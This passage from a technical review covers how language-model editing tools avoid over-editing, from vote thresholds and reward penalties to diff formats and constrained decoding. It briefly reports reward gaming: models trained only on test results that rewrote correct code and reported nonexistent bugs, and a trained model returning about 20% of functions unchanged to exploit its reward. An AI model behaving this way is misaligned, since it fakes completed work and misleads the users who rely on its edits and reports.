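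The researchers used eight answers per sentence and chose the threshold for each collection by testing the options on annotated examples. On web text with few errors, the best threshold for Llama 3.1 8B was all eight, which raised precision from 0.20 to 0.38 and F0.5 from 0.23 to 0.37. Voting helped much less, and sometimes hurt, on collections that needed heavy correction. Across ten differently worded prompts on the web text, voting raised Gemma 2 9B's average F0.5 from 0.28 to 0.36 and made the score vary slightly less from prompt to prompt.

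A higher threshold loses correct edits. On the web text, Llama's recall fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Some correct edits are lost because the model detects the error only some of the time, and others because the votes are split among several good repairs. For example, if five answers correct "The supplier deliver the goods", two might change "deliver" to "delivers", two might change "supplier" to "suppliers" and one might write "shall deliver". Every answer fixes the sentence, but with a threshold of three votes no edit is applied, so the mistake stays. A threshold of two is worse, because the software then applies both edits that have two votes and produces "The suppliers delivers the goods", which none of the answers contained.

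This problem would be more serious in code, where one change often depends on another. Voting could keep a call to a new function but discard the function's definition. Voting on code would require grouping dependent edits and running the tests on the combined result.

An edit can be wrong even if the model makes it in every answer. Keeping only the edits that Gemma 2 9B made in all eight answers still gave a precision of just 0.41 on the web text. Some of the edits counted as wrong were probably real corrections that the annotators had missed, but many must have been habits of the model. A model that always changes "shall" to "will" makes that edit in all eight answers, so the edit is kept.

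Voting over eight answers also means generating about eight times as much text as producing one. On the learners' essays, Karpo and Chernodub got an F0.5 of 0.688 from Qwen3-8B with a prompt tuned for that model, and 0.687 with voting over eight answers. Tuning the prompt first is therefore the better use of effort, at least for a developer with annotated examples to tune it on.

### Training with a penalty for large edits

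Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, on about 4,000 programs with planted faults. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce a given answer, here the known minimal repair. In a variant, the model writes eight repairs per program, and the researchers train it on the three smallest that pass. *Preference optimization* uses pairs of answers to train the model to favor the smallest passing repair over the largest.

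In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes 16 repairs for each program, software gives each a numerical reward, and training makes the repairs that beat the group's average more likely. If *e* is a repair's excess edit distance, the reward *r* is:

r = 0.1 − e, if the repair passes the tests

r = −0.2, if it fails

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05. One with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is less than a repair that doesn't work. The two score the same when the passing repair has an excess of 0.3, or about 33 unnecessary token changes in a function of 110 tokens. Ranking a working rewrite below a broken repair makes sense in practice because the tests catch the broken repair, while a reviewer has to read the rewrite.

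The researchers then tested the trained models on the fault types from training and on 20 new ones, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
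| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the known repairs gave excellent results only while the faults stayed the same, because the model had learned to undo the specific faults in its training data. The model also lost almost half its general programming score. Reinforcement learning worked much better. On new faults, it produced about half as much excess change as the next two methods, with nearly the same pass rate, and the model's general score didn't drop.

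The improvement comes from the penalty for excess changes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing gave an excess of 0.189 on new faults and a pass rate of 73.5%. In a separate comparison with one fault per program, the full reward, which includes the penalty, cut the untrained model's excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left its pass rate almost unchanged. Training a small set of add-on weights produced nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that training changed existing behavior without having to add a new skill.

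Planted Python faults are an artificial test, so the researchers also used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, limited to bugs inside a single method. Excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a 14-billion-parameter model, while both models' pass rates fell by 0.4 points. The training therefore reduced excess even in a language it had not covered. But the smaller model fixed only about 7% of these bugs and the larger one about 15%, so the excess figures are averages over a small set of presumably easy repairs.

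*PreciseCoder* (2026) objects to this kind of reward because edit size is only weakly related to passing the tests, so pushing models towards smaller edits leads to fewer correct repairs. Zhu and colleagues' results don't show this loss, perhaps because the faults they used always have a tiny repair. *PreciseCoder* does support their case against training on test results alone, which made models produce larger edits, rewrite correct code and report bugs in programs that had none. Its own training method reduced the average edit from 7–15 lines to 3, with pass rates similar to those from training on tests alone. *QiMeng-PRepair* handles the possible conflict between small edits and correct repairs by applying the edit penalty only when the model's repairs are correct often enough.

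### Rewards that make doing nothing attractive

CROCODIL, the training method that Zhong and colleagues developed, works on real changes to Rust functions, where nobody knows the smallest edit. It uses the developer's own change as a yardstick. The size *D* of an edit is the number of characters changed plus one, multiplied by the number of lines changed plus one. The reward is the product of a similarity score *S* and a test score *T*:

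S = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D(model) / D(developer))

T = 0.2 × (code builds) + 0.4 × (old tests passed) + 0.4 × (new tests passed)

The first term of *T* is 1 or 0, and the other two are fractions. "Old tests" are those the function passed before the edit, and "new tests" are those it failed. Because the scores are multiplied, a tiny edit that breaks everything scores zero.

An edit that passes every test scores about 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's edit, and 0.60 if it is twice that size on this measure. If the model returns the function unchanged and it still builds, it also scores about 0.60, because it passes the old tests and has a similarity score of almost 1, though it fails the new tests. The model can therefore score as well by ignoring the request as by carrying it out somewhat verbosely.

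After training on 355 such tasks, Olmo3 7B made edits about half as large as before. Its edits also shrank on tasks it solved both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come only from tasks it failed. On functions written by Qwen3.5 35B, the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. It also rose on the other three models' functions, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on functions Olmo3 7B had written itself.

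But the trained model returned about 20% of functions unchanged, although every task called for an edit. It was particularly bad at renaming. In one task it had to replace the error type `LexError` with `Reject` throughout a function. The untrained model did so, but the trained one kept the old type and made a change nobody had requested. The equivalent in a contract would be changing the supplier's name on some pages but not others. A developer who trains a model to edit less should test it on requests that can only be met with a large edit.

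### Training a grammar corrector to leave sentences alone

For grammar correction, Staruch and colleagues took a simpler approach and changed the training examples. These normally pair a faulty sentence with its correction. The team added examples in which a correct sentence, such as "Alice has a cat", is paired with itself, so that the model would learn that some sentences need no edit.

Gemma 2 9B had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.59 when trained only on faulty sentences. Adding correct sentences until only about 40% of the examples contained an error raised precision to 0.71 and lowered recall to 0.53. The researchers got a better F0.5 by training on all the faulty sentences first and the correct ones last, which is how they trained the model that scored 0.787.

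The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affects how much the last stage restrains the model. Raising it from 0.0000001 to 0.0000005 increased precision from 0.66 to 0.80 but reduced recall from 0.58 to 0.25. Developers have to find the right setting again for each model and dataset. Robinson also trained an editing model on sentences that needed no change, then added reinforcement learning with penalties for excessive edits.

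Park, Do and Lee (2025) argue in *Leveraging What's Overfixed* that small fine-tuned correctors may already be too cautious, and that learners also lose out when a tool misses their mistakes. Their system first has GPT-3.5 correct as many errors as it can, which produces many overcorrections. A smaller model then receives both versions of the sentence and restores the parts that GPT-3.5 should have left alone. On learners' essays, the system reached a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.78. GECToR, an established fine-tuned corrector, had the same precision but a recall of 0.59. Overcorrecting and then reversing the unnecessary changes can therefore find more real errors than only training a model to be cautious, but it requires running two models.

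All of this training changes what a model usually does. But a model with an average excess of 0.05 can still change "shall" to "will" in some contracts, and users can't tell from the average which ones.

### When the smallest edit is the wrong one

The smaller of two edits that work is not always better, though these methods mostly assume it is. Suppose a program reports a supplier's average delivery time and crashes when its list of orders is empty. The smallest fix makes it return zero for an empty list. But the list is empty because an import routine has been discarding every order with a date in a new format. After the fix, the report shows an average of zero days, and the crash that would have led someone to the import routine no longer happens.

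This patch isn't a minimal edit, because it doesn't fully carry out a request to fix the report. Benchmarks and rewards don't detect this, because they measure a repair's size and test results, and the patch does well on both. Zhu and colleagues planted only local faults, for which the local repair is right by construction, so their results don't cover deeper faults. Even with local faults, in 21% of its correct repairs to new faults, the model trained on known repairs changed fewer tokens than undoing the fault would have. Some of these repairs may be neater solutions, but size and test results can't distinguish them from patches that merely pass the tests.

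The reward can also penalize good work. Zhu and colleagues' audit of large repairs found some valid alternative fixes, and in training, any such fix with an excess above 0.3 would have earned less than a failure. A model trained to change as little as possible will also disappoint users who want a rewrite.

One approach is to infer from the request how much the user wants changed. *HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that reads the instruction and the original text and generates weight adjustments for that request alone. The same model can then edit differently when asked to "correct the spelling" than when asked to "put this in plainer English." Training also gives extra weight to the words that should change, because the unchanged words would otherwise dominate the training signal. On a standard measure of word overlap, the changed passages matched the reference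 edits 9–30% better than those of earlier editing models. This is only indirect evidence that the system correctly judges how much to change, and an instruction like "fix this paragraph" may not contain enough information for any system to judge that.

The tool can also ask the user which change to make. If the supplier clause says 30 days and a schedule at the back of the contract says 45, a request to remove the contradiction can be met with either of two equally small edits, and only the parties know which is right. *CONTRA* (2026) has coding agents look for questions whose answers would change what the code does. With a limit of five questions, it picked the necessary ones better than three other methods did, on all four agents tested. Agents that decided for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests a similar skill by having an agent question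 a simulated client before it builds new software. Both papers study questions about what the code should do, so it is still unknown whether agents can ask equally good questions about how much of it to change. A spelling correction needs no question, and a tool that asks one every time will soon annoy people.

For the delivery report, the best response is probably to leave the import routine alone and tell the user that it is discarding orders. The user can then ask for the larger repair. Agents can report the problems they find, at least in some cases. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, the agents that had the extra sentence reported the conflicts they found in all 160 of their runs. But those conflicts were between two files that were easy to see, and a model can't report a problem in an import routine it never looks at.

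## Choosing the form in which the model returns its edits

If a tool expects a complete document back, even a model trained to edit sparingly has to write out every word again, and any of those words could come out different. A developer can remove most of that risk by asking the model for only the change and having software copy the rest, though the software may then put the change in the wrong place.

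### One fix in five formats

Take a Python file with two similar functions:

```
 1  def late_orders(orders):
 2      late = []
 3      for item in orders:
 4          if item.days > 30:
 5              late.append(item)
 6      return late
 7
 8  def late_invoices(invoices):
 9      late = []
10      for item in invoices:
11          if item.days > 30:
12              late.append(item)
13      return late
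```

The user wants orders to count as late from day 30 and doesn't mention invoices. The minimal edit changes `>` to `>=` on line 4.

If the model returns the whole file, it writes all 13 lines and the software overwrites the old file. The software can't apply the edit in the wrong place, but the model could alter any other line. If the output hits a length limit, the end of the file is lost.

A search-and-replace pair contains the old text and the new text:

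```
SEARCH
    for item in orders:
        if item.days > 30:
REPLACE
    for item in orders:
        if item.days >= 30:
```

The software finds the old text and swaps in the new. Here the old text is the *anchor*, the text or line number that tells the software where an edit applies. Line 4 alone would be a poor anchor because line 11 is identical, so the model quotes line 3 as well. The edit fails if the model misquotes either line. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* that the edit can also fail if the file contains the same markers as the format.

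A unified diff, the format Git normally displays, adds line numbers:

```
@@ -3,3 +3,3 @@
     for item in orders:
-        if item.days > 30:
+        if item.days >= 30:
             late.append(item)
```

The header means that the hunk starts at line 3 and is three lines long in both the original and the edited text. The model has to write these numbers before it writes the hunk. Strict software rejects the hunk unless the quoted lines are exactly where the header puts them, while tolerant software looks for a similar passage elsewhere.

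Cheng and colleagues designed two formats around complete blocks of code. BlockDiff replaces a unit such as a loop or an `if` statement, and FuncDiff replaces a whole function. In this example, BlockDiff would start with the `if` statement on lines 4 and 5, find the same text on lines 11 and 12, and expand to the `for` loop, which is unique:

```
-    for item in orders:
-        if item.days > 30:
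-            late.append(item)
+    for item in orders:
+        if item.days >= 30:
+            late.append(item)
```

Software applies this as an ordinary text replacement, so the edit also fails if the model misquotes the old block. The model has to reproduce the unchanged lines inside the block and could alter them.

A structured list describes each edit as a record with named fields, usually in JSON, a common text format for data:

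```
[{"file": "orders.py", "function": "late_orders",
  "old": "item.days > 30", "new": "item.days >= 30"}]
```

The developer decides which fields the JSON includes. If one of them is a function name, the software can search only inside that function, so a short quotation is enough to find the text. The edit fails if the JSON is malformed, the function doesn't exist or the quotation is wrong.

### What coding tools use

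Widely used coding tools use different formats. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an Edit tool that takes an old string and a new string. The old string must match the file exactly, and it must occur only once unless the model sets an option to replace every occurrence. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, for developers building their own software, works similarly but also has an insert command that takes only a line number and the new text. Because this command doesn't quote any of the file's existing text, it contains nothing that would reveal a wrong line number.

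OpenAI's *Apply Patch* has the model return operations that create, update or delete a file, with the changes written in V4A, OpenAI's diff format. The developer's software applies each operation and reports to the model whether it succeeded.

GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which appear as a programmer types, combine a line number with a quotation. According to Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), each edit gives the file and line number, quotes at least one line to delete, and lists any lines to add. Even an insertion deletes an existing line and puts it back with the new text. In early experiments, this requirement reduced off-by-one errors in the line numbers. In the Python example, the line number 4 would show which of the two identical lines to edit, and the quotation would confirm the number.

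### InkSync's edit record

InkSync, the editing tool that Laban and colleagues built, uses a structured list for prose. For the spelling correction in the supplier clause, the model could return this record:

```
{"original_text": "recieving the order",
 "replace_text": "receiving the order",
 "component": "marker_TYPO",
 "replace_all": "0",
 "new_info": "0"}
```

The `component` field records which part of the tool suggested the edit, such as the chat or the typo checker. The `new_info` field indicates whether the replacement adds information that wasn't in the document. The model sets this flag itself but seems to do so reliably. Laban and colleagues labeled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's flags, and their labels matched the flags for 97.5% of the edits.

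If the text that an edit is supposed to replace isn't in the draft, InkSync discards the edit, so the document isn't damaged when the model misquotes a sentence. This rule can also discard a real correction, so a tool that follows it should tell the user how many edits it dropped.

InkSync's prompt also asks for small edits instead of one that rewrites a whole paragraph, so the user can accept some and dismiss others. In early tests, GPT-4 returned invalid output about 2–5% of the time, and InkSync then asked the user to try again.

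### When an edit doesn't fit the document

If the model quotes only `if item.days > 30:`, the software finds it on lines 4 and 11. It should reject the edit, report both matches and let the model retry with a longer quotation. Taking the first match would happen to work here, but it would change the rule for orders if the user had asked about invoices. InkSync takes the first match by default, though users see each suggestion in place before they accept it. Replacing every match is right for renaming a variable, but here it would over-edit by also changing the invoice rule. If a contract has two identical clauses and the user hasn't said which one to change, a longer quotation won't help, so the tool should stop and ask.

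If the model misquotes the passage it is editing, it can usually retry safely. Claude Code rejects an edit if the quotation differs from the file by even one space, and the model can then reread the passage and copy it correctly. Some software accepts near matches instead. Cheng and colleagues' software, for example, ignores differences in spacing and blank lines if it finds no exact match. That is reasonable for most prose but risky in Python or YAML, a format for settings files, because indentation affects meaning in both.

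Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, measured what happens when line numbers are wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 415 unified diffs, each changing one value in a settings file for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Davineni then applied the same diffs under different rules:

| Rule for applying the diff | Correct | Applied but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
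| Quoted lines must be exactly where the header puts them | 2.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Quoted lines must occur once, at any line number | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
| GNU patch, tolerant setting | 82.4% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| GNU patch, also ignoring spaces | 76.1% | 20.2% | 3.6% |

Most of the diffs that failed the strict rule had the right content but the wrong line numbers. GNU patch, a standard program for applying diffs, accepted nearly all of them, but it reported success even when it had put the change in the wrong place. In one kind of error, a diff meant to raise one service's processor allowance changed another's instead, because the lines around both were the same. Compared with requiring a unique match, the tolerant setting produced about 62 more correct edits and 58 wrong ones, which makes it a poor choice for a tool that commits changes without review.

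The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, since about 80 of the 83 tasks came from a single file full of similar entries, but contracts and tables of records also contain similar passages. A tool that finds only an approximate match should show it to the user or reject it, because an edit made in the wrong place produces no error to trigger a retry.

Retries help only when the model can fix what went wrong. In a separate run under the strict rule, Davineni gave Claude Sonnet 5 the error message and up to two more attempts. This raised the share of correct edits only from 1.2% to 10.8%, and the new diffs tended to fail in the same way. Changing the rule to ignore line numbers helped far more.

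The document can also change while the model is working. If the user adds a paragraph at the top, every line number below it is out of date, but quoted text still matches. If the user rewrites the quoted passage, InkSync treats the user's version as correct and records the suggestion as "implicitly dismissed." Claude Code can still edit a file that has changed since the model read it if the old string matches the current text exactly and only once. Otherwise, the model has to read the file again.

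An edit can stop making sense even though its anchor still matches. Suppose a colleague changes `days` elsewhere in the program to count working days. Line 4 still matches, but the number 30 now means 30 working days. For contracts and other documents where distant passages affect each other, it is safer to discard pending edits and generate them again whenever another part changes.

Some edits apply cleanly but still leave a defect. Microsoft lists patches whose added lines repeat the line that follows, leaving two copies of that line in the file. Software can check for this before applying the edit.

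When a request produces several edits and one fails, the tool can still apply the others if the edits are independent. If one of ten spelling corrections fails, for example, it can apply the other nine and report the failure. But a supplier's new name should appear everywhere in a contract or nowhere, so if one of those edits fails, the tool should apply none of them. OpenAI leaves this choice to the developer. In either case, the tool should log the outcome of every edit, as in *MOSCOPT* (2026), where each one counts as applied, skipped or an error.

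### Why ordinary diffs can lower accuracy

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a shorter format makes models worse at editing. They trained separate copies of three small coding models on each format, then measured how often the first attempt solved a Python editing problem. The table shows average results for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models. The last column gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average output on 80 problems with more than 300 tokens of code.

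| Format | Solved, 7B | Solved, 14B | Tokens written, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% | 63.9% | 648 |
| Unified diff with line numbers | 33.2% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% | 48.5% | not reported |
| Diff located by quoted text | 54.4% | 62.2% | 613 |
| BlockDiff | 56.0% | 64.1% | 570 |
| FuncDiff | 57.3% | 64.9% | 547 |
| FuncDiff or whole file, chosen by the model | 58.0% | 64.7% | 482 |

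Locating edits by line number caused the largest drop in performance. The software didn't check the surrounding text, so almost every edit applied, but many broke the code. Using quoted text instead recovered most of the loss, as long as the quotation was long enough. When the researchers cut it to the fewest lines needed to make it unique, the smaller model's score fell from 54.4% to 45.7%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to the fragments of code in a diff. Models learn from complete code, so a hunk that starts halfway through a loop is unnatural for them to write. The results for BlockDiff and FuncDiff fit that explanation. But the ordinary diffs also failed to apply more often because their anchors weren't unique, so some of the improvement with BlockDiff and FuncDiff probably comes from better anchors.

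Diffs also save less output than one might expect, because the model writes the old text as well as the new. On short functions, a diff can take longer to produce than the whole function. The researchers therefore developed AdaEdit, which trains models to use whichever format would be shorter. On the longer problems, AdaEdit with FuncDiff produced 26% less output than whole-file rewriting, with slightly higher accuracy. The trained 7-billion-parameter model picked the shorter of BlockDiff and whole-file output 91% of the time. GPT-5, given only instructions and one example, did so 57% of the time. A developer using a model without this training should probably have software choose the format based on the document's length.

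Search-and-replace also beat unified diffs for larger models in a second experiment. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real code changes and asked only for the diff, so the models didn't have to decide what to change. GPT-4.1 reproduced the new code exactly 95% of the time with search-and-replace and 81% with unified diffs. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did better with unified diffs, at 50% compared with 7% for search-and-replace. Line numbers don't explain GPT-4.1's lower score with unified diffs, because the software used them only when it needed them to place a hunk, and leaving them out lowered the score further, to 69%. Replacing the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL cut GPT-4.1's score to 8%, so a format that looks clearer to a person can be much harder for a model.

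Training can fix many formatting failures, but an edit that applies cleanly may still fail at its task. In Soni, Ghosh and colleagues' *SWE-Tester* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to write tests that reproduce reported bugs and return them as search-and-replace edits. Its edits could be applied on 18% of tasks before fine-tuning and 85% after, but even the fine-tuned model reproduced the bug only 6% of the time.

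### Naming the field instead of quoting text

Settings files and tables of records already have names for their parts, so the model doesn't have to quote the text it's changing. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) describes a JSON Patch as an ordered list of operations, each with an action (replace, add or remove), a path to the element and the new value. But a path to the fourth supplier in a list will point to a different company if someone inserts another above it, so it's better to identify a supplier by ID than by position.

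Davineni's tool has the model give the type and name of the Kubernetes resource, the field and the new value, so the model doesn't have to give a position in the file. Software finds the old value's exact characters and replaces only those, which leaves comments and spacing unchanged. If the field is missing or several resources match, the tool normally rejects the edit. All 415 test edits were correct, but the tool received the right field and value each time, so the test didn't measure whether a model would choose them correctly. In a separate test of difficult cases, the tool rejected 89% of the edits it should have rejected. It failed on YAML aliases, which reuse a value defined elsewhere in the file, by editing the line with the original definition instead.

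Whole-file rewriting did surprisingly well in the same study, at least with a strong model. Claude Sonnet 5 got 97.6% of its rewrites right, compared with 2.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which usually changed other fields too. But on six of the 83 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. It also wrote about 9,300 tokens to change one value, while an edit that names the field takes 50–150.

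### A compact edit can still be too large

Suppose a model answers the request for a spelling correction with a search-and-replace pair. The old text is the whole supplier clause, and the new text is the over-edited version with "will" and "after". The software applies the edit because the old text matches the contract exactly and occurs only once. This format keeps every other sentence in the contract unchanged, but it doesn't prevent the two unrequested changes in this one.

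A compact format limits where accidental changes can happen, but it doesn't make the replacement minimal. The 60 lines that GPT-5.4 inserted to fix an off-by-one error would fit in a single search-and-replace pair, and a list of ten small edits could contain nine that nobody requested. Microsoft's list of valid but inefficient patches includes some that delete lines and add them back unchanged.

Long anchors are more likely to match only one place, but they make this harder to avoid, because in a search-and-replace pair the model has to write the anchor twice and may alter it the second time. Where possible, the record should keep the words that locate the edit separate from the words it replaces, as in the structured list for `late_orders`, where the function name locates the edit.

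Most of these experiments used code or settings files, so the table's advice on prose and tables of records is an extrapolation.

| Document | Suggested format | Leave the document unchanged if |
|---|---|---|
| Short email or paragraph | Whole text, which software compares with the original | The output is cut off, or the user has edited the draft since the request |
| Contract or long report | List of edits, each with a clause number, original words and replacement | The words don't occur exactly once in that clause |
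| Code, small fix | Search-and-replace pair | The old text is missing or occurs more than once |
| Code, changes throughout a function | Replacement of the whole function | The old function doesn't match exactly |
| Code, suggestions during typing | Line number and quoted line | The line at that number is different |
| YAML or JSON settings | Named field and new value | The field is missing, ambiguous or an alias |
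| Table of records | Record ID, column, old value and new value | The ID isn't unique or the old value has changed |
| New file or near-total rewrite | Whole file | The output is cut off, or the file has changed since the model read it |

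## Constraining the output so that unchanged text is copied exactly

A model using a compact edit format still writes the replacement text freely, and sometimes returns an edit that the software can't read. *Constrained decoding* prevents most unreadable output by blocking any token that would break a stated rule as the model generates text. If the rule also makes the model point to unchanged text instead of writing it out, software can copy that text exactly.

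### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding makes the output follow a rule by limiting which tokens the software can pick. The software tracks how far the output has got under the rule, which is called the *state*. The state determines which tokens can come next. Before picking a token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then picks a token and updates the state.

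Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a rule that the output must be a decimal number and a vocabulary of only five tokens:

| Output so far | Allowed next | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ".", "42", ".2", "1" | "A" |
| "1" | ".", "42", ".2", "1" | "A" |
| ".2" | "42", "1" | "A", ".", ".2" |

After ".2", the number already has a decimal point, so the software blocks both tokens that contain another one. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and checking them all at every step would be slow, so Willard and Louf's software works out in advance which tokens each state allows. *XGrammar* and *llguidance*, two of the engines listed in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), do similar work for programming languages and data formats.

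*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that output fits the rule if the model finishes it, so the guarantee doesn't cover output that is cut off. If a length limit stops the model halfway through a list of edits, the closing bracket is missing and the software still can't read the list.

A fixed rule also can't check whether a name exists. It can require a column name at a certain point in a database query, but it will accept a column that isn't in the database. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, found such a column in all 90 queries of one test. Their system looks up the real names while the model is writing and blocks all others. This made generation 11–18% slower than with XGrammar. An editing tool could use the same method to restrict a model to clause numbers that are in the contract.

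Masking can also turn a forbidden edit into a permitted one that is worse. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that a mask checks only whether the output can still be completed, not how probable the valid completions are. Suppose a tool protects clause 5 of a contract. The model gives "delete" a probability of 0.6 and "replace" 0.4, and after "delete" it gives "5" a probability of 0.99. The mask allows "delete", because other clauses could follow, and then blocks "5", so the model has to delete a different clause.

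If every replacement is valid, complete edits that delete a permitted clause have a total probability of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, compared with 0.4 for replacements. Sampling complete valid edits in proportion to their probability would therefore choose a deletion about 1.5% of the time, whereas masking one token at a time chooses one 60% of the time. For this reason, the rule should always allow an output that changes nothing and reports that the model can't make the edit.

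### Early models that tagged words

Before large language models became the usual tool for editing, some researchers built models that labeled words instead of writing text. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) introduced LaserTagger, which marks each word "keep" or "delete" and can insert a phrase from a list of about 500. GECToR, which Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) built for grammar correction, chooses from 5,000 tags. In both systems, software copies every word that the model keeps. GECToR's developers also made it more cautious by raising the probability of "keep" and leaving sentences unchanged if they probably had no error. Together, these changes raised precision from 67% to 78% and lowered recall from 50% to 40%. Such models suit small corrections, but they can't insert text that their fixed lists don't cover, such as a supplier's new address.

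### Copying lines by number

In Copy-as-Decode, which Liu published in April 2026, a language model writes the new text and software copies the rest from the original. The model returns a short program made of two kinds of operation: one copies a range of lines, and the other supplies new text.

Take a five-line contract:

```
1  The supplier shall deliver the goods within 30 days.
2  The buyer shall inspect the goods on delivery.
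3  The buyer shall pay within 14 days of delivery.
4  The supplier shall repair any defect free of charge.
5  Either party may end this agreement with 60 days' notice.
```

The user asks to give the buyer 21 days to pay. Only line 3 changes, so the model should return this:

```
<copy lines="1-2"/>
<gen>The buyer shall pay within 21 days of delivery.</gen>
<copy lines="4-5"/>
```

Ordinary software, which Liu calls the resolver, then assembles the new contract. It copies lines 1 and 2 from the original, adds the new text, and then copies lines 4 and 5. The line numbers always refer to the original, so inserting text doesn't shift them.

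The copied lines are guaranteed to be exact because the model writes only their numbers, and the tool copies their text directly from the old contract to the new one. Even if the model ranks "will" above "shall" in line 1, it can't change the word.

To keep the program readable, Liu uses a *finite-state machine*, which is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. It has five:

| State | What the model may write |
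|---|---|
| Start of an operation | The start of a tag or, after at least one operation, the end of the program |
| Choice of operation | "copy" or "gen" |
| Line range | Digits, a hyphen and the closing quotation mark |
| New text | Anything, until the tag that closes it |
| End of program | Nothing, because software fills in the closing tag |

Software also fills in the fixed parts of the other tags, such as the word "lines", so the model chooses only the operations, the line numbers and the new text.

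This protects only the lines that the model copies. A program that supplies the whole contract as new text is also valid, and it copies nothing. Changing "14" to "21" means rewriting all of line 3, so the model could still turn "shall" into "will" there. In many contracts each paragraph is a single line, so correcting one spelling would expose the whole paragraph to changes. Liu describes a version that copies ranges of tokens, which would leave less text to rewrite, but hasn't trained a model to use it.

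Now suppose the model gets the last range wrong:

```
<copy lines="1-2"/>
<gen>The buyer shall pay within 21 days of delivery.</gen>
<copy lines="5-5"/>
```

The finite-state machine allows this program, and the resolver copies lines 1, 2 and 5 exactly. But the program omits line 4, so the supplier no longer has to repair defects. Someone who checked a diff of the two contracts would see that the line is missing.

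### Valid form, exact copying and the right edit

Editing tools can guarantee three different things, and it's easy to mistake one for another. Output has *valid form* if the software can read and apply it. *Exact copying* means that the text the software copies is identical to the original, character for character. The *right edit* does what the user asked and nothing else. Here is how four responses to the payment request compare:

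| Response | Valid form | Exact copying | Right edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy lines 1–2, new line 3, copy lines 4–5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy lines 1–2, new line 3, copy line 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whole contract rewritten, with "will" for "shall" in line 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Program cut off in the middle of line 3 | No | Nothing applied | Nothing applied |

Constrained decoding guarantees valid form if the model finishes its output, and using software to copy unchanged text guarantees an exact copy. Neither guarantees the right edit, because rules about form don't specify what the user meant. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about data, noting that a JSON response can match its required format and still be false. Developers need both checks on meaning after generation and human review to catch such errors.

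### How accurate the line numbers have to be

Liu first tested the resolver without a model. The test set had 154 edits to documents such as meeting notes and technical designs, 164 bug fixes in Python and 164 in JavaScript. Software worked out the ideal program for each edit by comparing the original with the correct version. The resolver rebuilt all 482 correct versions from these programs, which shows that the format can express the edits and the resolver can apply them, though not that a model can write the programs.

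Copying whole lines covered 98% of the tokens in the documents, but only 79% in JavaScript and 74% in Python. The code percentages are lower largely because the functions are short, so each rewritten line makes up more of the output.

Liu then shifted each line number in the ideal programs at random by −1, 0 or +1, and only 15.48% of the results still matched the correct version exactly. The five-line contract, whose ideal program contains the line numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, shows why the drop is so large. The 2 and the 4 each have a one-in-three chance of staying the same. The 1 and the 5 each have a two-in-three chance, because Liu moves any number that falls outside the document back to its edge. The chance that all four stay the same is 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 5%.

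A wrong line number can be a serious mistake. If the second range starts at 3 instead of 4, the contract gives the buyer both 21 days and 14 days to pay. Unlike a misquoted anchor, a wrong line number usually matches some other line, so the software copies that line without reporting an error.

In a small pilot, Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B to write the programs and tested it on 33 Python bug fixes that weren't in the training data. Liu did three training runs with each of two training sets, giving 99 attempts per set. The model got 12 exactly right after training on 131 examples and 17 after training on 385, a difference that could be due to chance. The untrained model got none of the 33 right. Every program from the trained models was well-formed, so all the failures came from choosing the wrong lines or text. With the larger training set, 63 of the 99 attempts had errors at both the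 start and the end of copied ranges, and another 15 had the right lines but the wrong new text.

Accuracy of 12–17% is far too low for a product, but the model was very small. In an earlier test on 131 document edits, Liu described the format to larger models in a prompt, without using the finite-state machine. GPT-5-mini got 80% of the edits exactly right and Claude Haiku got 50%. Current models would presumably do better, but a tool that gets one edit in five wrong would need a lot of checking.

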